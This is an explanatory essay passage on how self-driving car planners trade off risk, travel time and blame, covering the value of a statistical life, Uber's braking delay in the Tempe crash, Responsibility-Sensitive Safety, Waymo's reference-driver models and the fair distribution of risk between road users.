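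The reward used by Abouelazm and colleagues has several levels. Reaching the goal, crashing and leaving the road all end the run and override everything else. Otherwise the car loses a point whenever it breaks a traffic rule and gets a weighted sum of the remaining terms, each scaled to a similar range. Progress and risk have a weight of 1, driving style (keeping to the lane centre and near a target speed) has a weight of 1/4, and comfort has a weight of 1/16. Because these terms are added together, enough comfort can outweigh a little risk, which the lexical priority of the previous section would not allow. Progress is near the top because a car that gets too little reward for it may learn to stand still.

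The new risk term penalises the car for getting too close to something, even without a collision. Half of it uses a fixed clearance of 2 metres ahead and half a metre to the side. The other half depends on how the car and other road users are moving. When the car follows another vehicle, for example, the calculation assumes the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car speeds up for 0.3 seconds and then brakes more gently. The penalty is largest at the point of contact and falls to almost nothing at the desired clearance. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

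They trained cars on seven simulated junctions without traffic lights and tested them on three others. In the densest traffic, the runs ended as follows (the few that are missing ran out of time):

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and progress only | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| With driving style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| With the risk term as well | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

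The risk term cut collisions by 24 percentage points here, and by about 21 points on average across three levels of traffic. But some cars left the road instead, presumably while keeping their distance from other vehicles. The combined rate of collisions and road departures fell from about 63% to 52%.

That is a real improvement, but the objective still fails Knox and colleagues' test by a wide margin. Reaching the goal earns at most 50 points, and a crash loses between 25 and 50, depending on the speed. Ignoring points collected along the way, a car that crashes at top speed once for every successful trip can score as well as a parked car, which scores 0. The risk term trained the car to detect danger earlier, but nobody had based the crash penalty on how much harm a crash does.

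### The value of a statistical life

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money. If fuel, lost time, repairs and injuries all have a price, the planner can add them up without weights. Some of these prices already exist. For deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020.

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, and each would pay $130 to remove it. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $13 million. The name is misleading, because the figure is based on what each person would pay for a very small reduction in risk, not on a price at which anyone would agree to die.

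If we also put a dollar value on time, we can weigh deaths against delay. At $13 million per death and $20 per hour of delay, one death counts as much as 650,000 hours, or about 74 years.

### Deriving the best speed

These prices are enough to work out how fast a car should go on an open road. At a speed of *v* km/h, a kilometre takes 1/*v* hours, so if an hour is worth *w* dollars, the time costs *w*/*v*. Suppose the risk of a death per kilometre is *r*₀ at some reference speed *v*₀ and grows with the fourth power of speed. If *V* is the value of a statistical life, then

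cost per km = *w*/*v* + *V* × *r*₀ × (*v*/*v*₀)⁴

As an illustration, we can use the round numbers *w* = $20, *V* = $13 million, *v*₀ = 100 km/h and *r*₀ = 5 deaths per billion km. The fourth power is also an assumption. At 100 km/h, each kilometre costs 20 cents in time and 6.5 cents in risk.

Going faster lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is lowest where a small change in speed makes no difference to it, which means that its derivative is zero:

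−*w*/*v*² + 4 × *V* × *r*₀ × *v*³/*v*₀⁴ = 0

Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*w* × *v*₀⁴ ÷ (4 × *V* × *r*₀))^(1/5) ≈ 95 km/h

At that speed, a kilometre costs about 21 cents in time and 5 cents in risk. Any speed from 85 to 105 km/h costs only about 2% more in total.

The best speed falls as the value of a life rises, but slowly, because of the fifth root:

| Value of a statistical life | Best speed | Time for 100 km | Deaths per billion km |
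| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.3 million | 150 km/h | 40 minutes | 26 |
| $13 million | 95 km/h | 63 minutes | 4.1 |
| $130 million | 60 km/h | 100 minutes | 0.6 |
| $1.3 billion | 38 km/h | 159 minutes | 0.1 |

A walking pace of 5 km/h would be the best choice only if we valued a life at about $32 trillion. No finite value makes the best speed exactly zero, but the best speed approaches zero as the value grows without limit.

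The model leaves out the danger from faster traffic behind, because it assumes the risk falls to zero as the car slows to a halt. It includes deaths but not injuries, and it leaves out fuel and comfort. It also assumes the same risk at every moment of the drive, whereas a real car should slow down near a school and can speed up again afterwards. Besides speed, a planner chooses the distance to the car in front and the size of the gaps it will accept. These choices also trade time against risk, and each would need its own estimate of how it changes the risk.

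### What American speed limits imply

Governments make this trade-off when they set speed limits. In 1987, the US government allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and 40 states did so immediately. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) found that speeds in those states rose by only about 2.5 mph, or 4%, but the fatality rate rose by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

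At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. The states that raised their speed limits presumably thought the time saved was worth more than the lives lost, so they valued a life at no more than this amount. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the amount is about $3 million today, far below the Department of Transportation's figure. If the states had used a value close to the official one, they would have kept the lower speed limit. The economist John Quiggin also noted in *More research on speeding and road deaths* (2004) that the result was lower than most estimates from other methods, such as those based on the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs.

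A rate of 125,000 hours per death values a life at about 14 years of delay, compared with 74 years in the speed model. With the lower figure, the model's best speed rises from 95 to about 132 km/h. The study also gives reason to doubt that risk grows with the fourth power of speed. If a 4% rise in speed really caused 35% more deaths, risk on these roads grew with nearly the eighth power of speed, and the best speed with the original 74-year figure would be about 90 km/h. The best speed is therefore much more sensitive to the value of a life than to the exact shape of the risk curve.

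In a simple comparison, average speeds and deaths were almost unrelated, probably because people slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore looked only at the changes in speed that came from the new limits. Anyone who estimates risk from recordings of human driving faces the same problem, because the places where people drive slowly are often dangerous.

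### Objections to pricing lives

One objection is that nobody knows the right price. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated this value separately for 21 states. The estimates ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and a negative value makes no sense. The spread was no wider than chance would produce, so it is little evidence of real differences between the states. The average across all the states was $1.14 million, but only three estimates were based on a statistically significant result, and those three averaged $2.31 million. If journals publish only significant results, the published figure will be about twice as high as it should be.

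The method also assumes that legislators knew what the new limits would do and acted on the wishes of ordinary voters. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find this plausible, because a widely circulated report had set out the evidence and no state later reversed its decision. But legislators might have ignored the report or wanted to please drivers who were already breaking the old limit. If so, their decision doesn't show how anyone weighed deaths against travel time.

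People with more money will pay more to avoid the same risk. If a car used local figures for what people will pay, it would count a death in a rich neighbourhood as worse than a death in a poor one and drive faster through the poor one. A single national figure avoids this, but valuing passengers' time raises the same problem. If a passenger's time is worth $200 an hour instead of $20, the best speed in the model rises from 95 to 150 km/h, and people outside the car bear part of the extra risk. Valuing everybody's time equally would remedy this, but it means ignoring what passengers would actually pay to save time.

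A person who picks 95 km/h over 60 for the car accepts some extra deaths to save time, whether or not they calculate the trade. Some people understandably object to putting any price on a life, but the car has to drive at some speed, and an explicit price at least lets others see the choice and argue about it. A better objection is about who should choose. A report for Indiana's transport department, which Ashenfelter and Greenstone quote, says that setting speed limits involves value judgements that belong to politics. A company that sets the price of a life in its software makes the same kind of judgement without a vote.

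### Uber's one-second delay

Engineers can also make this trade-off by choosing a threshold, without putting an explicit value on risk. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described the car's emergency braking in detail.

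Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. They defined an emergency as any situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat could take over during this delay, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

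If the danger remained after that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it was too late for that, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

In Tempe, the sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It detected that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. It then suppressed braking for a second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

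We can roughly estimate the effect of the delay. The car was about 22 metres away when the one-second delay began. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared over that whole distance, it would have hit her at about 17 mph, which she would have been much more likely to survive. But even without the delay, the car couldn't have braked that hard over the whole distance, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. The limit keeps rides smooth, but it also restricted the car's braking in this emergency.

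The delay was one of several failures. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to keep its radar from interfering with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

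Nor was it foolish to worry about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for nothing can injure its passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and the NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable from a technical point of view. Whether it is depends on how often the alarms are real and how bad each mistake would be. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are real, *L* the extra harm from braking a second late for a real hazard, and *F* the harm from braking hard for nothing. Waiting is better only if

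*q* × *L* < (1 − *q*) × *F*

If braking late for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, waiting to brake makes sense only when fewer than about 1 in 1,000 alarms are real. A fixed one-second delay is the same whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a person. It is also the same whether or not another car is close behind, though that is what makes braking for a false alarm dangerous. An objective with an explicit penalty for each mistake could have let the self-driving car delay braking for the bag and brake at once for the person.

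After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay and then removed it. It also allowed braking to build up four times as fast and had the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so we can't infer from this how many false alarms the delay had prevented at 45 mph.

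## What the car may assume about other drivers

In rush-hour traffic on a three-lane motorway, a car in the middle lane has other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If the driver on the left swerves towards it, the car cannot get out of the way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this scene to show that no car can guarantee safety by its own behaviour. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it, and the car in the middle has no such action. A rule against getting boxed in would forbid driving on any motorway with more than two lanes, because that position arises there sooner or later. Such a rule, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". This is the garage argument applied only to danger from other drivers. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018), in *Generating Comfortable,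 Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, agree that a car cannot avoid every situation in which someone else could hit it.

Every driver assumes some things about other drivers, for instance that an oncoming lorry will stay on its side of the road. A self-driving car needs such assumptions too. The more it assumes, the faster and closer to others it can drive.

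### A promise not to cause crashes

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, designed their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model to keep a car from causing crashes, rather than to keep it out of every crash. RSS is their interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose acts could harm others. They put numbers on what a careful driver may assume about other people, and prove that a car following the RSS rules will not cause a crash if those assumptions hold.

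Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof of safety because they think road tests can never be enough. They argue that society will accept self-driving cars only if their rate of fatal accidents is a thousandth of the human rate. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

RSS has five rules:

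1. Stay far enough behind the car in front to be able to stop in time.
2. Leave other cars enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule comes with a formula for the smallest safe gap. Suppose the car in front brakes hard. In the worst case, the car behind is speeding up at that moment, takes a while to respond, and then brakes more gently than the car in front. The gap it needs is

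gap = *v* × *t* + ½ × *k* × *t*² + (*v* + *k* × *t*)² ÷ (2 × *m*) − *u*² ÷ (2 × *M*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The response time is *t*, and *k* is the most the car behind might accelerate during it. After that, the car behind brakes at *m* or harder, while the car in front brakes at *M* at most. The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front, which the car behind can also use.

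One car follows another, both travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The car behind takes half a second to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 84.5 metres to stop. A car in front that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 39 metres, so the safe gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39, or about 58 metres. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the safe gap is 12.75 + 56.3 − 52.1, or about 17 metres.

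The proof considers each dangerous period in turn. While the gap is larger than the formula requires, the cars are not touching. Once the gap becomes too small, the car behind must, after its response time, brake at *m* or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The formula leaves just enough room for this, whatever the car in front does within its limit, so each dangerous period ends without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) states this rule in a formal language and proves it with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and blocked views, and show that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road obeyed RSS.

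### The value choice inside the assumptions

The same car at the same speed can be "safe" at 17 metres or at 58, depending on what it assumes about braking:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Braking the car behind relies on | Safe gap at 25 m/s | Headway (gap in seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 17 m | 0.7 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 58 m | 2.3 |
| 12 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 71 m | 2.8 |
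| No limit | 4 m/s² | 97 m | 3.9 |

In the last row, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would not allow traffic to flow normally. A higher limit covers more of what can happen but makes the driving more defensive, and they want regulators to set the limit.

If cars are 5 metres long and all keep the 58-metre gap, about 1,400 an hour can pass along one lane. With the 17-metre gap, about 4,100 can. Choosing the braking limit therefore means deciding how much delay to accept for protection against a sudden stop. In the first section's weighted sum, the ratio of two weights set this trade-off. In RSS, the choice of braking limit sets it, although a limit in metres per second squared looks like a physical fact about brakes.

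Weast (2020) worked at Intel, which developed RSS with Mobileye. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, he points out that a car that had to guarantee it would never hit the car in front would have to assume that every car can brake like a racing car. It would keep very long gaps, slow down traffic and annoy other drivers. He expects the right assumptions to differ between countries, because people in Germany and Italy have different ideas of a safe distance.

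Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies its RSS software, takes its braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb used in German driving schools, though it notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². With its suggested starting values, which also include a one-second response time, a car at 50 km/h needs a gap of about 41 metres to the car in front, compared with the 25 metres common in German practice.

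The assumptions about sideways movement are even more clearly a compromise. A car 2 metres wide in a lane 3 metres wide has half a metre to spare on each side. Intel assumes that a driver in the next lane drifts sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s² for two seconds and then corrects at 0.8 m/s², which adds up to exactly half a metre. If the assumed drift were any larger, two cars could not pass in neighbouring lanes without violating the rule. The limit therefore depends on what keeps motorways usable, and a driver who exceeds it by swerving at 1 m/s² crosses the half metre in one second.

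If an assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the car follows at 17 metres because it assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s², and the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car hits the one in front with a speed difference of about 34 km/h. Read literally, the RSS rules make the driver in front responsible, because they also forbid braking harder than the limit. Someone who stopped hard for a child would be to blame for being hit from behind. A regulator could prevent this by setting the limit higher, but cars would then have to leave longer gaps.

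### Ice, worn tyres and other people's brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the formula as part of a joint project to validate RSS externally. The main problem they found is that the formula needs values the car doesn't have. The car in front may have better tyres or upgraded brakes, and how hard it brakes depends even on the driver's leg strength. The car's own brakes may be wet, worn or overheated. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, so less is left for braking.

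A car that assumed the worst value for everything would be safe, but nobody would want it, because it would always keep the gap needed on an icy hill, which is much longer than the gap needed on a dry, flat road. Koopman and colleagues also reject using probabilities in the formula, because this would give up much of the benefit of a proof. Instead, they divide driving conditions into many small domains, each with strict limits, so that the car has a provable gap for each. This seems a real improvement. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right domain, since it can still mistake a patch of ice for a wet road.

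They also found a flaw in the original formula, which compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the car behind has much better brakes, it can hit the car in front while both are moving, even if it would have stopped short of the other's final position. For example, when a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², both at 25 m/s, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the corrected version requires nearly 2 metres.

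Later work has mostly tried to find better parameter values. Calibration studies summarised in *VLM-CASE* (2026) suggest that values based on average human driving may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. *VLM-CASE* therefore uses a model that interprets camera images to adapt the safety margins to the surroundings. A project described in the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* looks for representative values in recordings of American drivers. Recordings can show how hard people brake, but not how much delay is acceptable in return for protection against the hardest braking.

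Another weakness is that RSS doesn't account for how likely other drivers' actions are. With a limit of 8 m/s², the car must always allow for another driver braking at 7.9, however rare that is, but may ignore braking at 8.1. A risk cap has the same kind of abrupt cutoff. The reply is that RSS only limits what the planner may do. Within those limits, the planner can still forecast what people will probably do and choose accordingly. Naumann and colleagues build a car this way. Its main planner relies on other drivers to cooperate, for example by letting the car go first through a narrow stretch of road. A second planner runs alongside and makes sure that the car does not cause a collision if they don't cooperate.

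### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

A car can cause no crashes and still be in many that it could have prevented. Weast gives the example of a car that has a green light while another driver runs the red. Under traffic law, the car may go ahead, and the crash would be the other driver's fault. But the car can avoid the crash, and RSS requires it to brake. One expert consulted for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) likewise thinks that automated cars should detect red-light runners and brake in time.

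Under RSS, the car may assume that other road users will behave properly until one of them has behaved improperly and the situation has become dangerous. Under the fifth rule, the car must then avoid the crash if it can do so without endangering anyone else, even if it is in the right.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian standing at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out, the car must stop if it still has room, but it is not responsible for a collision if it doesn't. At 50 km/h, with a half-second response and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 19 metres to stop. A careful driver who saw a child playing at the kerb might slow down while still much farther away. RSS allows this but doesn't require it because, they argue, a duty to prevent every accident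 could force cars to drive extremely slowly all the time.

Hidden road users raise the same problem. Under the fourth rule, the car must allow for someone behind every parked van, but only someone who moves at a reasonable speed. The speed that counts as reasonable for a hidden child determines how fast the car may pass. If the child runs out faster than that, the child's behaviour was "unreasonable" by definition. (The next section takes up whether a person's own mistake should make their injury count for less.)

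Under RSS, nobody is responsible for some crashes. For example, the first of three cars in a line is stationary. The second swerves around it at the last moment, and the third, whose view was blocked by the second, hits the stationary car. The third car was entitled to assume that the second was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The second broke the rules but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that there is no clear responsibility here. They don't require the third car to allow for a hidden stationary car, because that would take a gap of about 45 metres at 30 m/s, and ordinary motorway traffic drives closer than that.

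The RSS rule for merging is harder to defend. If a car pulls out of a side road and the driver with priority still has room to brake, RSS requires that driver to brake and lets the other carry on. If they collide, only the driver with priority may be to blame under RSS, although most people would put at least some of the blame on the one who pulled out. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* raises this objection and replies that RSS will never clear a self-driving car that human judgement would blame. According to the paper, the car will brake for others when it has priority and can merge in an "assertive, yet safe" manner when it doesn't. But the claim about merging doesn't answer the objection, since the car may still pull out expecting someone else to brake.

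Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the rules as a contract in which each road user keeps certain promises and may rely on everyone else to keep theirs. A car that respects the contract is not responsible for an accident, which would give manufacturers a clear limit to their liability. Hasuo sees this as a major advantage, because unclear liability can keep a company from putting its cars on the road. This limit is also a good reason not to let companies choose what their cars may assume about other people, because each added assumption reduces their liability.

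### Who causes the crashes

Most serious crashes that involve robotaxis seem to be other people's fault. Between July 2024 and February 2025, Waymo reported 38 crashes that led to an alleged injury or set off an airbag, according to a tally on the developer site SegmentFault. In 34 of them, other road users seemed mostly or entirely to blame, often because they drove into a stationary Waymo or into its path. One was clearly Waymo's fault, and two seem not to have involved a collision.

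The worst crash of that period was a real case of the boxed-in car. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla doing about 95 mph hit several vehicles stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* calls it the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless car. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested* reports that a year later, in Tempe, Arizona, a driver ran a red light and hit a second car, and the impact pushed both into two Waymos. A crash report that appears to describe the same collision, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph while it waited in a queue at the lights. In both cases, only an objective cautious enough to keep the Waymo off the road would have made a difference.

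Other cases are less clear. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist, who died, and that vehicle's driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). The Waymo was right to yield, but a verdict on fault doesn't tell us whether the way it slowed down contributed to the crash. For that, we would need to know how suddenly it slowed and whether it could have started slowing earlier and more gently.

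The share of a self-driving car's crashes that other drivers cause is hard to interpret. When two ordinary drivers collide, each is on average equally likely to be at fault, so a typical driver would be blameless in about half of such crashes. Waymo's share is roughly nine in ten, which suggests that its cars cause far fewer crashes than the drivers around them. But the share would also rise if the cars provoked more crashes by stopping where nobody expects it. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing how often other drivers hit a Waymo with how often they hit a human-driven car on the same roads.

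The tally also leaves out minor crashes, including collisions with objects such as gates, barriers and chains, which are hard to blame on other drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, investigated such collisions by Waymos, some of which involved no other vehicle. It found 109 crash reports, only one of which involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

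### What planning benchmarks count

Researchers who develop planners often count only at-fault collisions too. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, replays recorded traffic and gives a plan a score of zero if it leads to an at-fault collision with another road user. It ignores some other collisions, such as those in which something hits the car while it is stopped. Le Large and colleagues also check only for at-fault collisions.

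The other cars in a recording cannot react to the planner. If the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind will drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Counting such collisions would penalize planners for braking.

But the rule also excuses a planner that brakes too sharply for a real driver behind it to stop in time. Leaving room for a driver who might run a red light or drift out of their lane does not improve a planner's score on this measure either. Engineers tuning the software to raise its score therefore have no reason to make it allow for such mistakes, unless doing so improves another part of the score.

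Recorded drives contain few sudden hazards. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) adds some by editing objects, such as a crossing pedestrian, into the car's path in recorded scenes, then compares a model's plans for the edited and original scenes. Alpamayo 1.5, one of the models tested, collided in more than half of the samples even when instructed to stop immediately. This failure is more serious than not allowing for another driver's mistake, because the hazard was already in view.

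### The attentive human as a standard

Waymo instead judges its cars by how well they avoid crashes that other people start, compared with an attentive human in the same situation. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) introduced a model of such a human, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), who is never drunk, tired or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies the model to reconstructed fatal collisions, notes that nobody drives like this all the time.

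The comparison starts from a conflict, where two road users will collide unless one of them does something. Waymo simulates the conflict once with its own software in control and once with NIEON. NIEON takes over with the position and speed that Waymo's car had at that point, responds after a delay like a human's, and brakes or steers. The two runs show whether Waymo's software or NIEON avoids the crash or makes it less severe. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a programme of such tests, all using conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. Waymo (2022) says it used these tests, among other methods, before it removed the human drivers from its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco, and that it still uses them to judge new software.

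This standard can count a crash against the car even when another driver was at fault. For example, a Waymo does badly on the test if it hits a driver running a red light whom NIEON would have avoided.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness* distinguishes between staying out of conflicts and responding well once in one. NIEON measures only the second, however, which is a serious limitation. It starts with the speed and position of the car under test, even if they result from that car's earlier mistakes. Suppose a car passes a row of parked vans too fast and a child runs out. NIEON has to brake from the same excessive speed. If it also hits the child, the car looks no worse than an attentive human, although such a human would have passed the vans more slowly.

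On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a school zone, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Children near schools do cross in the wrong place, so we need to know how fast a careful driver would have been going there, as well as how quickly they would have braked.

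Waymo's newer model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), could help with this. Waymo (2026) developed it with Delft University of Technology and published it in Nature Communications. It treats driving as an effort to minimise surprise. The simulated driver forms and updates beliefs about what others will do, then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. NIEON mainly models when a human would respond, while ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. ReD runs without human annotation, so it could cover thousands of scenarios.

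One worry about both models is that Waymo built them and judges its own cars by them, and a slightly slower reference driver would make those cars look better. Waymo has partly addressed this by publishing its methods in journals, releasing ReD's research code for non-commercial use, and working with regulators and standards bodies. Academics can now check the model, but somebody still has to decide what "careful and competent" means, much like choosing the braking limit in RSS.

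A human standard can also be too lenient for a machine. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. A human who responds after one second and brakes at 8 m/s² hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. A self-driving car that responds after half a second and brakes equally hard stops 6 metres short. If needlessly slow software made the car hit the pedestrian at 14 km/h too, it would still meet the human standard. RSS is stricter here, because its fifth rule requires the car to avoid the crash if it can. But RSS is more lenient about the seconds before, when the pedestrian is still at the kerb and a careful human might already be slowing down. I see no reason not to hold the car to both standards.

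Some researchers already use careful-driver models and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) together. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous behaviour by another vehicle and then tests who was responsible. It keeps the other vehicle's path fixed and replaces the car's response with that of a reference driver. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the car should have avoided it too. The main reference driver is a model that brakes gradually as danger grows, based on a United Nations standard for a careful and competent driver. A second careful-driver model and RSS serve as checks, because one reference driver may avoid a crash that another cannot.

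## Who bears the risk

A self-driving car is passing between a truck in the lane on its left and a cyclist at the edge of the road on its right. It can pass a little closer to either one. Suppose that closer to the truck, the car's passenger has a 6 in a billion chance of serious injury and the cyclist has a 2 in a billion chance. Closer to the cyclist, the two figures swap. (The truck driver is practically safe either way.) The total is 8 in a billion in both positions, so an objective with a single term for risk rates them equally. The choice then depends on something trivial, such as the distance from the lane centre.

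The car's position hardly matters on one trip, but a fleet with the same software takes the same position every time. Over a billion such passes, the fleet will seriously injure about eight people either way, but its position determines whether about six of them are passengers or about six are cyclists.

In a patent granted in 2014, two engineers from Google's self-driving project describe a self-driving car in the middle lane with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. The self-driving car moves away from the truck, and so towards the small car. Over millions of miles, this probably means slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers and slightly more for people in small cars, who never agreed to the added risk.

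Most early debate about the ethics of self-driving cars was about a rare situation modeled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, the software must either hit a child or swerve into a wall and kill the passenger. The example assumes that the car has only two options and knows how each will end, whereas a real planner has many options and can only estimate how likely each outcome is. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014), Goodall asked instead when a car should expose its own passengers to a small risk to protect other people from an equal or greater one. That question can come up at any time on an ordinary drive. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction and thinks the hard questions come from mundane ones, such as how a car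 should behave at a crosswalk. He argues that a city has to agree on the answers because they affect everyone in it.

### The Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) include the distribution of risk in the car's objective in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their university, TUM (2023), announced the planner as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly rather than make an either/or choice. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

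Like other planners, this one first generates many candidate paths. A neural network forecasts each road user's future position as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely one. The planner uses these forecasts and the shapes of the vehicles to calculate the probability *p* that a given path leads to a collision with each road user.

It then estimates the harm *H* to each person on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible). The estimate depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes that person's speed:

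Δ*v*₁ = *s* × *m*₂ ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Here *s* is the speed at which the two road users meet, *m*₁ is the mass of the person's own vehicle (or just the person, if on foot), and *m*₂ is the mass of whatever it collides with. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, and they meet at 30 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. If the same car meets a 15,000 kg truck at 30 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 27 km/h and the truck's by less than 3 km/h. The car's passenger is therefore vulnerable to the truck but a danger to the cyclist.

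A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

*H* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁ × Δ*v* − *c*₂))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They deliberately left out age, sex and damage to property. Each person's risk *R* on a path is *p* × *H* at the most dangerous moment.

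The planner then applies a risk cap, called the maximum acceptable risk. It sorts the candidates into four levels: physically impossible, headed for a collision, over the cap, and valid. It chooses from the best level that has any candidates, so the car always has an option, which a strict cap would not guarantee. If no candidate is valid, the planner ignores travel time and comfort and considers only risk until a valid one is available.

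Among valid candidates, the planner minimises the sum of a risk cost, a mobility cost and a comfort cost. The risk cost combines four principles. For *n* road users, they are:

- **Total risk:** *B* = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) ÷ *n*. Dividing by *n* keeps the scale the same on busy and empty roads.
- **Equality:** *E* = the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- **Worst harm:** *M* = (the largest *H*)^γ. This ignores how likely the harm is. It follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to whoever is worst off.
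- **Responsibility:** *S* = *r*₁*R*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ, where *r* is between 0 and 1 and measures how far each person is responsible for the danger.
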